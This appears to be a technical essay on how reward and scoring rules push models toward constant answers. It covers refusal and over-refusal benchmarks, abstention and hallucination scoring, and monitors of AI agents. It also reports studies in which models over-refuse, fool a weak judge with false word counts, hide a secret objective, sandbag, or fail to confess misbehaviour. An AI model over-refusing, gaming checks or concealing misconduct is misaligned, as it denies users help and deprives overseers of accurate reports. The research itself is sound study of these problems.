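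The choice of comparisons can also make a model less likely to refuse. Lambert and colleagues tested two versions of the chat model Zephyr that differed only in how its developers had filtered the preference data. One version preferred a refusal on 79.2% of the prompts that called for one, and the other on 61.7%. Lambert and colleagues attributed the difference to the removal of refusals from the data. Both versions preferred to answer about 97% of the safe prompts, so removing the refusals reduced safety with almost no gain in helpfulness.

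### Testing both sides

Refusing everything gets full marks on a test with only harmful prompts, which is the flaw of the forecaster's dilemma, and complying with everything gets full marks on a test with only safe ones. *XSTest* therefore uses both kinds. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes it as having 250 safe prompts in ten categories and 200 matching unsafe ones. A model that always complies handles 56% of the prompts correctly and one that always refuses handles 44%, so both policies are easy to detect, especially if the two groups are scored separately.

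*OR-Bench* (2024) automatically generates prompts that provoke over-refusal, which allows a much larger test. It counts a refusal as over-refusal if a safe and plausible answer was possible. One of its examples, taken from OpenAI, is a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods in order to look out for them. Such cases are harder to label than the balloon example because a shoplifter could ask the same question.

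*RewardBench* applies the paired approach to reward models. Each item has a prompt, a refusal and a compliant answer, and the reward model is right if it scores the better response higher. The table shows results on prompts adapted from *XSTest*, followed by the benchmark's overall safety score, which also covers three sets of prompts that call for refusal. The last two rows are calculated.

| Reward model | Prefers refusal when it should | Prefers an answer when it should | Average of the two | Published safety score |
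|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 100.0% | 87.2% | 93.6% | 92.2 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 81.2% | 91.2% | 86.2% | 78.2 |
| Beaver 7B, cost model | 99.4% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 81.8 |
| PairRM | 36.4% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 40.1 |
| Beaver 7B, reward model | 15.6% | 78.8% | 47.2% | 29.4 |
| Always prefers refusal | 100% | 0% | 50% | 79.2 |
| Always prefers an answer | 0% | 100% | 50% | 20.8 |

Some of these models come close to giving a constant answer, though none does so completely. PairRM chose the refusal on only 9% of a separate set of dangerous prompts and 1% of a set of offensive ones. The Beaver cost model chose the refusal on nearly every unsafe prompt and almost two thirds of the safe ones.

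The two Beaver models come from Safe RLHF, a Peking University project that scores harm and helpfulness separately and combines the scores during training. The cost model, which scores harm, can therefore be expected to strongly prefer refusals, and this is a fault only if a developer uses that model alone. The helpfulness model preferred a refusal slightly more often on safe prompts (21.2%) than on unsafe ones (15.6%), so its scores were no use for deciding when to refuse.

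The published safety score favours refusal more than Lambert and colleagues seem to have intended. They list 154 *XSTest* prompts that call for refusal and 250 that call for an answer, but their averages can be reproduced only by swapping those two weights. With the swapped weights, a reward model that always prefers refusal scores 79.2, ahead of Tulu 2 13B. With the listed weights, it would score 66.2, Tulu would rise to 79.5 and the Beaver cost model would fall to 73.5, reversing the order of Tulu and Beaver. The separate columns do not depend on the weights, and they show which model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

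### Benchmarks that reward one side

By 2025, leading reward models scored well on safety, but the best-known test no longer measured over-refusal. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the pairs with sets of four responses, from which the reward model must pick the best. In the safety section, three responses in each set comply with the request, and the correct answer is always the one that does not. A reward model that always preferred refusal should therefore score 100%, while the leading models scored between 88% and 97%.

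The same problem makes improvements hard to interpret. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models from one base model, the best one scored 81.1% on safety with one collection of comparisons and 88.0% with another. The second collection may have trained it to recognize harmful requests better, or only to score refusals higher.

Their work suggests that failing to refuse plainly harmful requests had become the less common fault. Most recent models refused correctly, so the team had to use weak or deliberately unsafe models, and jailbreak others, to get enough compliant answers for the benchmark.

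RefusalBench, from the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), has the opposite bias. Its 166 prompts cover 32 kinds of request that leading models usually refuse. A model scores by complying in 29 of these categories and by refusing in the other three, which include self-harm and human trafficking. If the prompts are spread evenly across categories, always complying would score about 91 and always refusing about 9. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode, Grok 4 scored 51.3, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 15.4 and GPT-5 scored 11.3. The developers chose prompts that other models refuse, so the low scores are weak evidence of how those models treat ordinary requests. The scores also reflect a disagreement about which requests are harmful, which changing the metric cannot resolve.

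### Paying for more than the right refusal

If a reward pays only for refusing or complying correctly, a bare "I can't help with that" earns full marks on every harmful prompt. OpenAI changed this for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each response a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and multiply them:

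reward = h × s

A severe violation of the safety policy sets s to 0, and a milder one lowers it. A response can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining the refusal and offering a safe alternative.

To illustrate the effect, suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness, a cautious, general answer 0.6 and a bare refusal 0.1. The full answer is unsafe if the request is harmful, and the other two are always safe.

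| Response | Reward, harmless request | Reward, harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 0 |
| Cautious answer | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A bare refusal is now never the best choice, however many training prompts are harmful. But the model can adopt a new constant policy of being cautious with everyone. If it can't tell the requests apart and more than 40% of them are harmful, the cautious answer earns the most on average. If nearly all of them are harmless, full compliance still earns the most, with an average close to 1. Multiplication also keeps the reward from going below 0, so a seriously dangerous answer earns 0, only slightly less than a useless one. The design makes the safe constant answer more useful, but the model still has to learn to distinguish requests.

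Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled comparison, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and the other with the new reward. The version trained with the new reward was safer on "dual-use" prompts, whose purpose is unclear, and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, on which a bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice 2 and a concrete alternative 3. The gains were small on benign and dual-use prompts, where helpfulness matters more.

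Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Judged safe, refusal training | Judged safe, new reward | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The controlled pair is the better evidence, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. The new version was at least as safe, and reviewers clearly liked it more. A shift towards either constant policy would not produce both results.

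The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts was equal and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

An example in Yuan and colleagues' paper shows a possible drawback of the method. o3 gave full technical details for igniting a material used in fireworks when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a slightly reworded request for the same details. GPT-5 withheld the details even for the engineering version, and pointed to safety standards and licensed professionals instead. This is more consistent, and prevents misuse by anyone who words a request innocently. But a legitimate fireworks technician who could get the details from o3 can't get them from GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues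 count such a response as partly helpful, while a benchmark like *OR-Bench* might count it as over-refusal.

Other designs keep the refusal decision but change how refusals are worded or rewarded. *ALTSTEER* (2026) preserves the boundary between requests that a model refuses and those it answers, but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a special reward for harmless prompts, which averages a helpfulness reward model's score with GPT-5-mini's verdict on whether the response is a refusal. Its reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had the highest overall score in *RewardBench 2* and scored 96.7% on safety. The use of a separate check for refusals fits the suspicion that a high safety score on that benchmark does not protect against over-refusal.

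### Why guessing pays

Most tests of factual knowledge give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so the best policy is never to abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason why models still invent facts after training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

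Kalai and colleagues compare two models with the same knowledge. One indicates when it is uncertain and never invents an answer, while the other always guesses. Because the model that guesses scores higher on most current benchmarks, they think adding more hallucination tests will not help much while the main benchmarks continue to penalize uncertainty. They propose changing how those benchmarks are scored. Their account of the incentive is convincing, but it doesn't show how much of any particular model's guessing comes from benchmarks.

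A scoring rule that counts abstaining as correct makes it too attractive. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replied "I have no comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. The benchmark therefore also measures whether answers are informative, and the same model would score zero on that.

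### A third value for abstaining

A reward with three values can avoid both extremes. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

The third value also lets the algorithm learn from questions that are too hard. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. If the reward is −1 for everything except a right answer, both get −1 and their advantages are zero. With three values, the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer gets −1. If a group contains abstentions and right answers, the abstentions get the negative advantage instead.

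Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's test questions when the model could read documents found by a search. The truth score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Truth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
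| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument. The three-valued reward halved the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, so it was not abstaining at random.

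Always abstaining gives a truth score of 0. Both untrained models that Wei and colleagues tested did worse, averaging below 0 over four sets of questions, with and without documents. After training with the three-valued reward, all four averages were positive, between 5.7 and 25.6. But on MuSiQue, where a question takes several steps to answer, the trained models scored between −0.6 and −7.7, so always abstaining would have done slightly better. The models were trained only on CRAG, and seem to have been overconfident on harder questions.

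Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The second column below shows how likely an answer must be to be right before answering earns a higher expected reward than abstaining. The last column shows the truth score recalculated with half a point for each abstention.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Truth score | With half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
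| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 51.6 |

They conclude that the neutral reward gives the best balance, partly because their truth score also gives abstentions 0. For a user who values an honest "I don't know" at half a right answer, the model trained with +0.5 is the best of the three. The right reward therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, as the threshold rule implies.

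GRPO's standardization is a likely reason the abstention rate changed less than one might expect from such different thresholds. In a group with only abstentions and wrong answers, the advantages are the same whether the reward for abstaining is −0.5, 0 or +0.5. The exact reward affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

Telling a model directly when to abstain can work less well than using the three-valued reward alone. In a supervised method called R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and trained the model to say "I don't know" if all were wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the training data, the model then abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. It had solved 83.0% before training, so a lack of ability can't explain this nearly constant abstention. The model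 trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. Wei and colleagues also added the same information to the three-valued reward by giving +1 for abstaining on questions the model had always failed. The truth score on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7, perhaps because the list of failed questions went out of date as the model learned.

### Reading a hallucination rate

The AA-Omniscience benchmark, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, asks 6,000 difficult factual questions and tells the model to answer only if it is confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its hallucination rate as

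wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The denominator leaves out the questions the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

In the first results, from November 2025, the rate on this measure was 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, 64% for Grok 4 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

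A model that abstained from every question would have a rate of 0%, better than any of these, but would never give a user a correct answer. A low rate is therefore good only if accuracy is also reasonably high. The table shows the same models' rates and accuracy. The last two columns are calculated from the first two and rounded.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Right minus wrong |
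|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Haiku gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, but also fewer than half as many right ones. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, but a model that always abstains is useless to anyone who wants an answer.

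The last column is the benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, which runs from −100 to 100 and uses the same three values as *TruthRL*. GPT-5 and Haiku have similar scores despite very different hallucination rates, because what Haiku gained by abstaining more often only slightly outweighed what it lost by answering fewer questions correctly.

The index does not fully remove the reward for abstaining. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model which always abstained would score 0 and rank fourth against the 36 models they tested, since only three scored above zero. None of the 36 came close to always abstaining, as the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

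## Reporting anomalies that seldom occur

A monitor that watches an AI agent may see thousands of harmless actions for every one that goes wrong. Suppose it reads 100,000 actions, of which 0.1% are real problems, and has the same recall (80%) and false alarm rate (5%) as the earlier detector.

| | Problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 |
| No alert | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 |

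Only 1.6% of the alerts are right. If a person needs five minutes to check each one, finding the 80 real problems takes about 420 hours, or more than five hours per problem. Better recall would hardly help, since even if the monitor caught all 100 problems, only 2% of its alerts would be right. For half the alerts to be right, the monitor could raise only 80 false alarms on 99,900 harmless actions, a false alarm rate of about 0.08%.

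One way to lower the false alarm rate over all actions is to send fewer of them to the monitor. In 2026 OpenAI described an automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, that approves or refuses actions reaching outside the agent's sandbox, a restricted workspace. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions it saw, and 99.93% of all actions went ahead, which implies that it reviewed only about 8% of them. Even if every refusal was a mistake, the false alarm rate over all actions was about 0.07%. But a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100% on both approval measures. OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure recall, the share of them that the reviewer catches, so the company tested it on synthetic ones.

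### Feedback that reaches only the alerts

Developers can use people's responses to alerts as a reward, for example +1 when a reviewer confirms an alert and −1 when the reviewer dismisses it. Reviewers see every false alarm, but they learn of a miss only if someone discovers the problem another way. If the reward for not raising an alert is 0, the monitor above loses 4,915 points by raising its alerts and would score higher if it never raised one.

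Penalizing the misses that people do discover only partly corrects this. Let c be the penalty for a discovered miss and d the share of misses that anyone discovers. By the earlier threshold formula, an alert then pays when the probability of a problem exceeds

t = 1 ÷ (2 + d × c)

Suppose a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, and c is 99. If people discover every miss, the threshold is about 1%, so alerts that are right 1.6% of the time are worth raising. If they discover one miss in ten, the threshold rises to 8.4%, and the monitor earns more by staying silent. Alerting and staying silent earn this monitor the same reward when people discover 62% of misses. A developer who knew the discovery rate could divide the penalty by it to restore the right average penalty, but the penalties would then be rare and very large.

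Bottman and Oblomkov modelled undiscovered misses by rewarding the verdict "correct" without running any tests. They also modelled reports that nobody properly checks, using a "lottery" in which reporting a fault earned a random reward with the same average as the checked reward at the start. On logic puzzles where reporting initially earned 5% less than the unchecked answer, all four runs with real checks got worse and then recovered, recognizing 68% to 85% of the conclusions that did not follow. All four lottery runs collapsed. Real checks had rewarded the model for better reports, which eventually made reporting worthwhile. Reviewers who confirm or dismiss alerts without looking would remove that incentive.

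### Automated code review

Code review is a deployed example of this trade-off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the OpenAI reviewer that comments on proposed changes to software. They deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want comments that maximize

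chance of being right × cost saved − cost of checking − chance of being wrong × cost of a false alarm

A comment is therefore worth making if the chance that it is right exceeds

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

If checking a report takes five minutes, a false alarm wastes another ten, and a missed bug would waste an hour, reporting is worthwhile when the probability that the bug is real exceeds 21%. For a bug that would waste ten hours, the threshold is 2.5%. A reviewer that applied one confidence cut-off to all bugs would report too few serious ones or too many trivial ones.

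When Trębacz and colleagues train the model that writes code, they make the opposite choice and aim for automatic checks that catch as many mistakes as possible. They accept some false alarms there because nobody has to read them. They warn that a single verifier used for both purposes could fail at both.

In deployment, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a revision, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. These figures are only a rough guide to precision, since an author can act on a bad comment or ignore a good one. They also suggest that faults worth a comment are fairly common in new code, which makes it much easier to be right half the time than at a base rate of 0.1%.

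Recall is harder to measure. OpenAI tested it on issues people had already confirmed, so bugs nobody had noticed did not count as misses. Trębacz and colleagues also report, without giving a figure, that fewer accepted changes needed a later bug fix, which is better evidence that the reviewer catches real faults.

In *The Verification Stack* (2026), OpenHands, the maker of another review bot, defines precision as the share of the bot's suggestions that authors adopted. A proposed change on which the bot made no suggestions counts as having perfect precision. If OpenHands averages precision over changes, a bot that commented on 10 changes out of 100 and was wrong every time would score 90%, and a bot that never commented would score 100%. OpenHands also measures recall, which would expose the silent bot, but defines it as the bot's share of all adopted suggestions, so a bug that neither the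 bot nor a person mentioned affects neither number. The average time to accept a change has fallen by 58% since the bot was introduced, but a bot that approved everything might also reduce that time.

### Human inspectors and planted targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a mock baggage-screening task. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Training does not prevent the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers, who notice road hazards less often when hazards are rare.

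When targets are rare, people become more reluctant to report them. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that they produce fewer hits and false alarms, and answer "absent" sooner. An accuracy reward would favour the same reluctance. But people also look at fewer objects in each image, which weakens their evidence. The code verifier ARBITER similarly had less evidence after it stopped running most of its tests. Lowering the cut-off for reporting can correct excessive caution, but it doesn't help people find targets they never looked at.

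Changing the payoffs helps somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, but when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, improved detection, and it also increased false alarms.

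Airports use a related method called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a fictional weapon or bomb to the image of a real bag, and after the screener responds, it reveals that the threat was a test. Supervisors know where every fictional threat is, so they can measure recall without waiting for a real attack, and screeners get feedback on their misses.

The same method would help measure a monitor's recall. If the developer of the earlier monitor planted 2,000 known problems among the 100,000 actions, an estimated recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. With only the 100 real problems, the margin would be about eight points, even if someone eventually found them all. Planted problems also correct the one-sided feedback, because the developer learns about every planted problem the monitor misses.

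The evidence that planting targets makes inspectors better at finding real ones is weaker. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Planted targets also have to resemble real ones, because a monitor could learn to recognize crude fakes, and its measured recall would then show little about how well it finds real problems.

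### Training models to report their own faults

Another way to discover misses is to ask the model that did the work. The two constant policies are then to always deny a miss and to always admit one.

A reward for solving the task can discourage a model from admitting failure, because admissions appear only in failed answers. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied this with GRPO, which lowers the probability of every part of a failed answer, including the sentence that admits the failure. They first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to report its failures on an arithmetic puzzle, then trained it in 20 separate runs that rewarded only correct solutions. The runs solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Changing how the software divided each batch, which affects only rounding, produced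 admission rates from 19% to 85%.

But the average admission rate fell only slightly, from 68% before training to 63% after. Shielding the admission from the penalty raised disclosure by 19 points in a pilot with three pairs of runs, but larger follow-ups found no clear effect. The main problem was that nothing in the reward maintained the behaviour. Feng and colleagues roughly halved the spread in disclosure between runs by penalizing departures from the starting model on failed answers, but the share of puzzles solved fell by six points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the same penalty raised average disclosure from 32% to 80%, and the model also solved slightly more puzzles.

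Directly rewarding the model for admitting failure worked only while it still sometimes did so. In programming experiments, once such admissions had disappeared from the model's sampled answers, the reward produced no accurate reports of failure.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a reward designed to encourage honesty. After its main answer, the model writes a "confession" that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and assesses whether it followed each one. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on the task and admits it can therefore keep the reward for its answer and also earn the reward for honesty.

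Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty wins if the judge accepts a true confession more often than it accepts a false denial. Their argument gives the direction of the incentive, but its size also depends on the base rate of misbehaviour, π. If the judge always accepts an accurate report of good behaviour, the average gain from confessing honestly instead of always denying is

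π × (acceptance rate of true confessions − acceptance rate of false denials)

With acceptance rates of 90% and 50%, the gain is 0.2 when half the answers involve misbehaviour but only 0.0004 when 0.1% of them do. Confessions partly avoid this problem because they cover every instruction, and minor lapses are much more common than serious misconduct.

OpenAI tested the idea with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and it learned to fool the judge by adding false word counts after them. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the model came to report nearly all its failures. Its confessions were also highly accurate when its answers followed the instructions, so it had not simply learned to report a failure every time.

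OpenAI then tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so recall depends on how often the model misbehaved. It failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made the model more likely to admit misbehavior clearly, but changed little when the model had not misbehaved, because most of those confessions were already accurate. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, where clear admissions became less common. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a restriction on its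 deployment.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used supervised examples instead of a reward. They trained GPT-4.1 on 385 factual questions, each answered once correctly and once incorrectly, with the model then stating truthfully whether its answer was right. Half the 770 examples therefore contained an admission. In the tests, the model carried out longer tasks, and in half the runs it had a secret objective and instructions to conceal it. The untrained model always denied having one, so its F1 was 0. The trained model made false admissions in 0% to 1% of the runs without a secret objective, and its F1 was 0.98, which implies that it admitted about 96% to 97% of the secret objectives.

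These rates would be less impressive if misconduct were rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a false admission rate of 1% would make only about 9% of admissions true. The tests were also too small to rule out a 1% rate. They included 80 runs without a secret objective, and even if none had produced a false admission, the true rate could be as high as 3.7%. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, similarly observed almost no false reports on harmless runs after training agents to report misbehaviour as it happened.

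False confessions are more common in some models than in others. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about four traits they had not been trained to have, including inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama 3.3 70B confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two Qwen models confessed in 0% to 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been accurate, since a model can invent citations without being trained to, but a developer who saw only the confessions could not tell which were true.

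### Anomalies that last for a while

Software that monitors sensors or servers checks for anomalies in a time series, a sequence of measurements taken over time. A fault may last for hundreds of measurements, and one alert may be enough for an engineer to act. Many researchers therefore scored detectors with "point adjustment", which counts every moment of an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any of them.

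This rule strongly favours random alerts. Suppose anomalies last 500 moments each and make up 5% of the data, and a detector flags 1% of all moments at random. It has a 99.3% chance of flagging at least one moment in each anomaly, so its adjusted recall is 99.3%. With a false alarm rate of 1%, its precision is 84% and its F1 is 0.91. Without the adjustment, its F1 would be 0.02.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared random scores with seven published methods on five widely used data sets, using the cut-off that gave each method its best F1. The last column is calculated from the share of anomalous moments in each data set.

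| Data set | Random, adjusted | Best published method, adjusted | Random, unadjusted | Always flag, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.220 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| MSL (spacecraft) | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| SMAP (spacecraft) | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.081 |

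With point adjustment, random scores beat every published method on four of the five data sets. SMD was the exception because its anomalies are shorter, so random flags are less likely to hit them. Without the adjustment, random scores did about as well as always flagging, since the best cut-off for a useless score flags nearly everything.

Without the adjustment, the published methods had F1 scores between 0.190 and 0.217 on MSL, little or no better than always flagging. Kim and colleagues also used the size of the sensor readings as an anomaly score, with no trained model, and got an F1 of 0.239.

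They proposed a compromise called PA%K, which counts a whole anomaly as detected only if the detector flags more than K% of it. On the SWaT data, a trained model scored 0.88 and randomly generated anomaly scores got 0.41, averaged over all values of K. Other researchers proposed measures that give credit for flags near an anomaly ("affiliation") or average the results over different tolerances for timing errors ("volume under the surface", or VUS). VUS has versions based on the ROC curve and the precision-recall curve.

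In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested these replacements on 250 series with one anomaly each. The table gives the share of series on which detectors with no skill reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score, either in one random attempt or in the best of 41.

| Score | One attempt | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 98% |
| VUS, ROC version | 4% | 60% |
| VUS, precision-recall version | 2% | 8% |
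| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 14% |

The replacements therefore work for a single attempt, but a researcher who tries many random seeds and publishes the best result can still get a high score on some of them. When a series has only one anomaly, a random ranking can easily get a high ROC area by luck. Its precision-recall area usually stays close to the share of anomalous moments, which had a median of 0.34%. This is a reason to prefer the precision-recall area, and McDermott and colleagues' argument about class imbalance does not address it. The precision-recall area does not fully prevent the problem, because on another collection, NAB, the precision-recall version of VUS failed on 25% of the series.

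*The Elephant in the Room*, by Liu and Paparrizos, introduced TSB-AD, a benchmark built from 1,070 series that uses the precision-recall version of VUS as its main score. On its test set of series with several measurements at each moment, the best published result that *LEAP* (2026) lists is 0.48. This is far below the adjusted F1 scores above 0.9 that once made the problem look nearly solved.

VUS still gives some credit for chance, and a wider timing tolerance gives more. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes a correction based on

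(score − expected random score) ÷ (perfect score − expected random score)

A random detector then averages 0 at any tolerance. Individual random attempts still vary around that average, so the best of 41 would usually score above 0.

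## Rebalancing data and rewards

An accuracy reward favours a constant answer because most of the reward comes from the common class. Developers can remove that advantage by changing how often each class appears in training, or how much each case counts. Either change also makes the judge more likely to report the rare event, so it can raise far too many alarms on data where events are rare.

### Equal pay for both constant answers

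Suppose a reward pays k/π for a hit, k/(1 − π) for a correct silence and nothing for a wrong verdict. Always flagging then earns π × k/π, which is k, and never flagging earns (1 − π) × k/(1 − π), which is also k. Any other judge earns

k × (recall + 1 − false alarm rate)

Under these rewards, a policy beats both constant policies if its recall exceeds its false alarm rate. The rewards weigh misses against false alarms as the Peirce score does, so flagging a case raises the expected reward whenever the probability of an event is above the base rate π.

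*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* tested such a reward in GC-RL, a method that trains one model both to solve mathematics problems and to critique solutions. At each training step the model writes five answers to each problem. It also writes five critiques of each of a batch of stored earlier answers, and ends every critique with a verdict of "correct" or "wrong". In the standard version, a right verdict earns 0.7. The weighted version pays 0.35 divided by the frequency of the class. Early in training, only about 10% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were right, which gives these rewards:

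| | Standard | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct", when the solution is right | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| "Wrong", when the solution is wrong | 0.7 | 0.39 |
| Always "correct", average | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Always "wrong", average | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Perfect judge, average | 0.7 | 0.7 |

As the solver improved, the share of right answers rose to about 45%, and the two weighted payments converged to 0.78 and 0.64.

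According to the paper, the weighted reward does not push the model toward either answer on a solution it is uncertain about. That holds if the model has no information beyond the base rate. But if the model gives a solution an even chance of being right, "correct" earns 1.75 on average at the early frequencies and "wrong" earns 0.19.

### What GC-RL found

The alternative to weighting was a filter that kept one right and one wrong answer for each problem and discarded problems where all five answers were right or all were wrong. The critique scores below are averages over five test sets, each with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

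| Answers used for critique training | Critique accuracy | Solving accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 74.9% | 57.3% |
| Random sample, weighted rewards | 77.4% | 58.0% |
| Equal numbers of right and wrong | 78.6% | 59.3% |

Even the uncorrected run scored above the 50% that a constant verdict would get, so it did not collapse to a single answer, although "wrong" was by far the more common label early on. The imbalance lowered its score by 3.7 points, and weighting recovered about two thirds of that.

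The filter beat weighting on all five test sets, but it did more than equalize the labels. In a random sample, most answers to hard problems are wrong, so a critic can do fairly well by judging the problem and ignoring the solution. Weighting by overall frequency doesn't prevent this, but the filter does because it pairs one right and one wrong answer to the same problem.

The project also tried rewarding the model 0.8 for correctly rejecting a solution and 0.6 for correctly approving one. This means the model should reject a solution when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 43%, rather than 50%. As intended, the model's approvals became more reliable, but it approved fewer of the right solutions. Swapping the two rewards had the opposite effect.

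Another experiment added a reward for useful critiques. The model revised its answer after reading the critique, and if the revision was right, the critique earned an extra 0.7 for a verdict of "wrong" or 0.1 for "correct". This bonus did not depend on whether the verdict was true. Calling a right solution "wrong" could therefore earn 0.7 if the revision stayed right, compared with 0.8 for approving it. These rewards strongly favour rejection, yet accuracy improved at both solving and critiquing.

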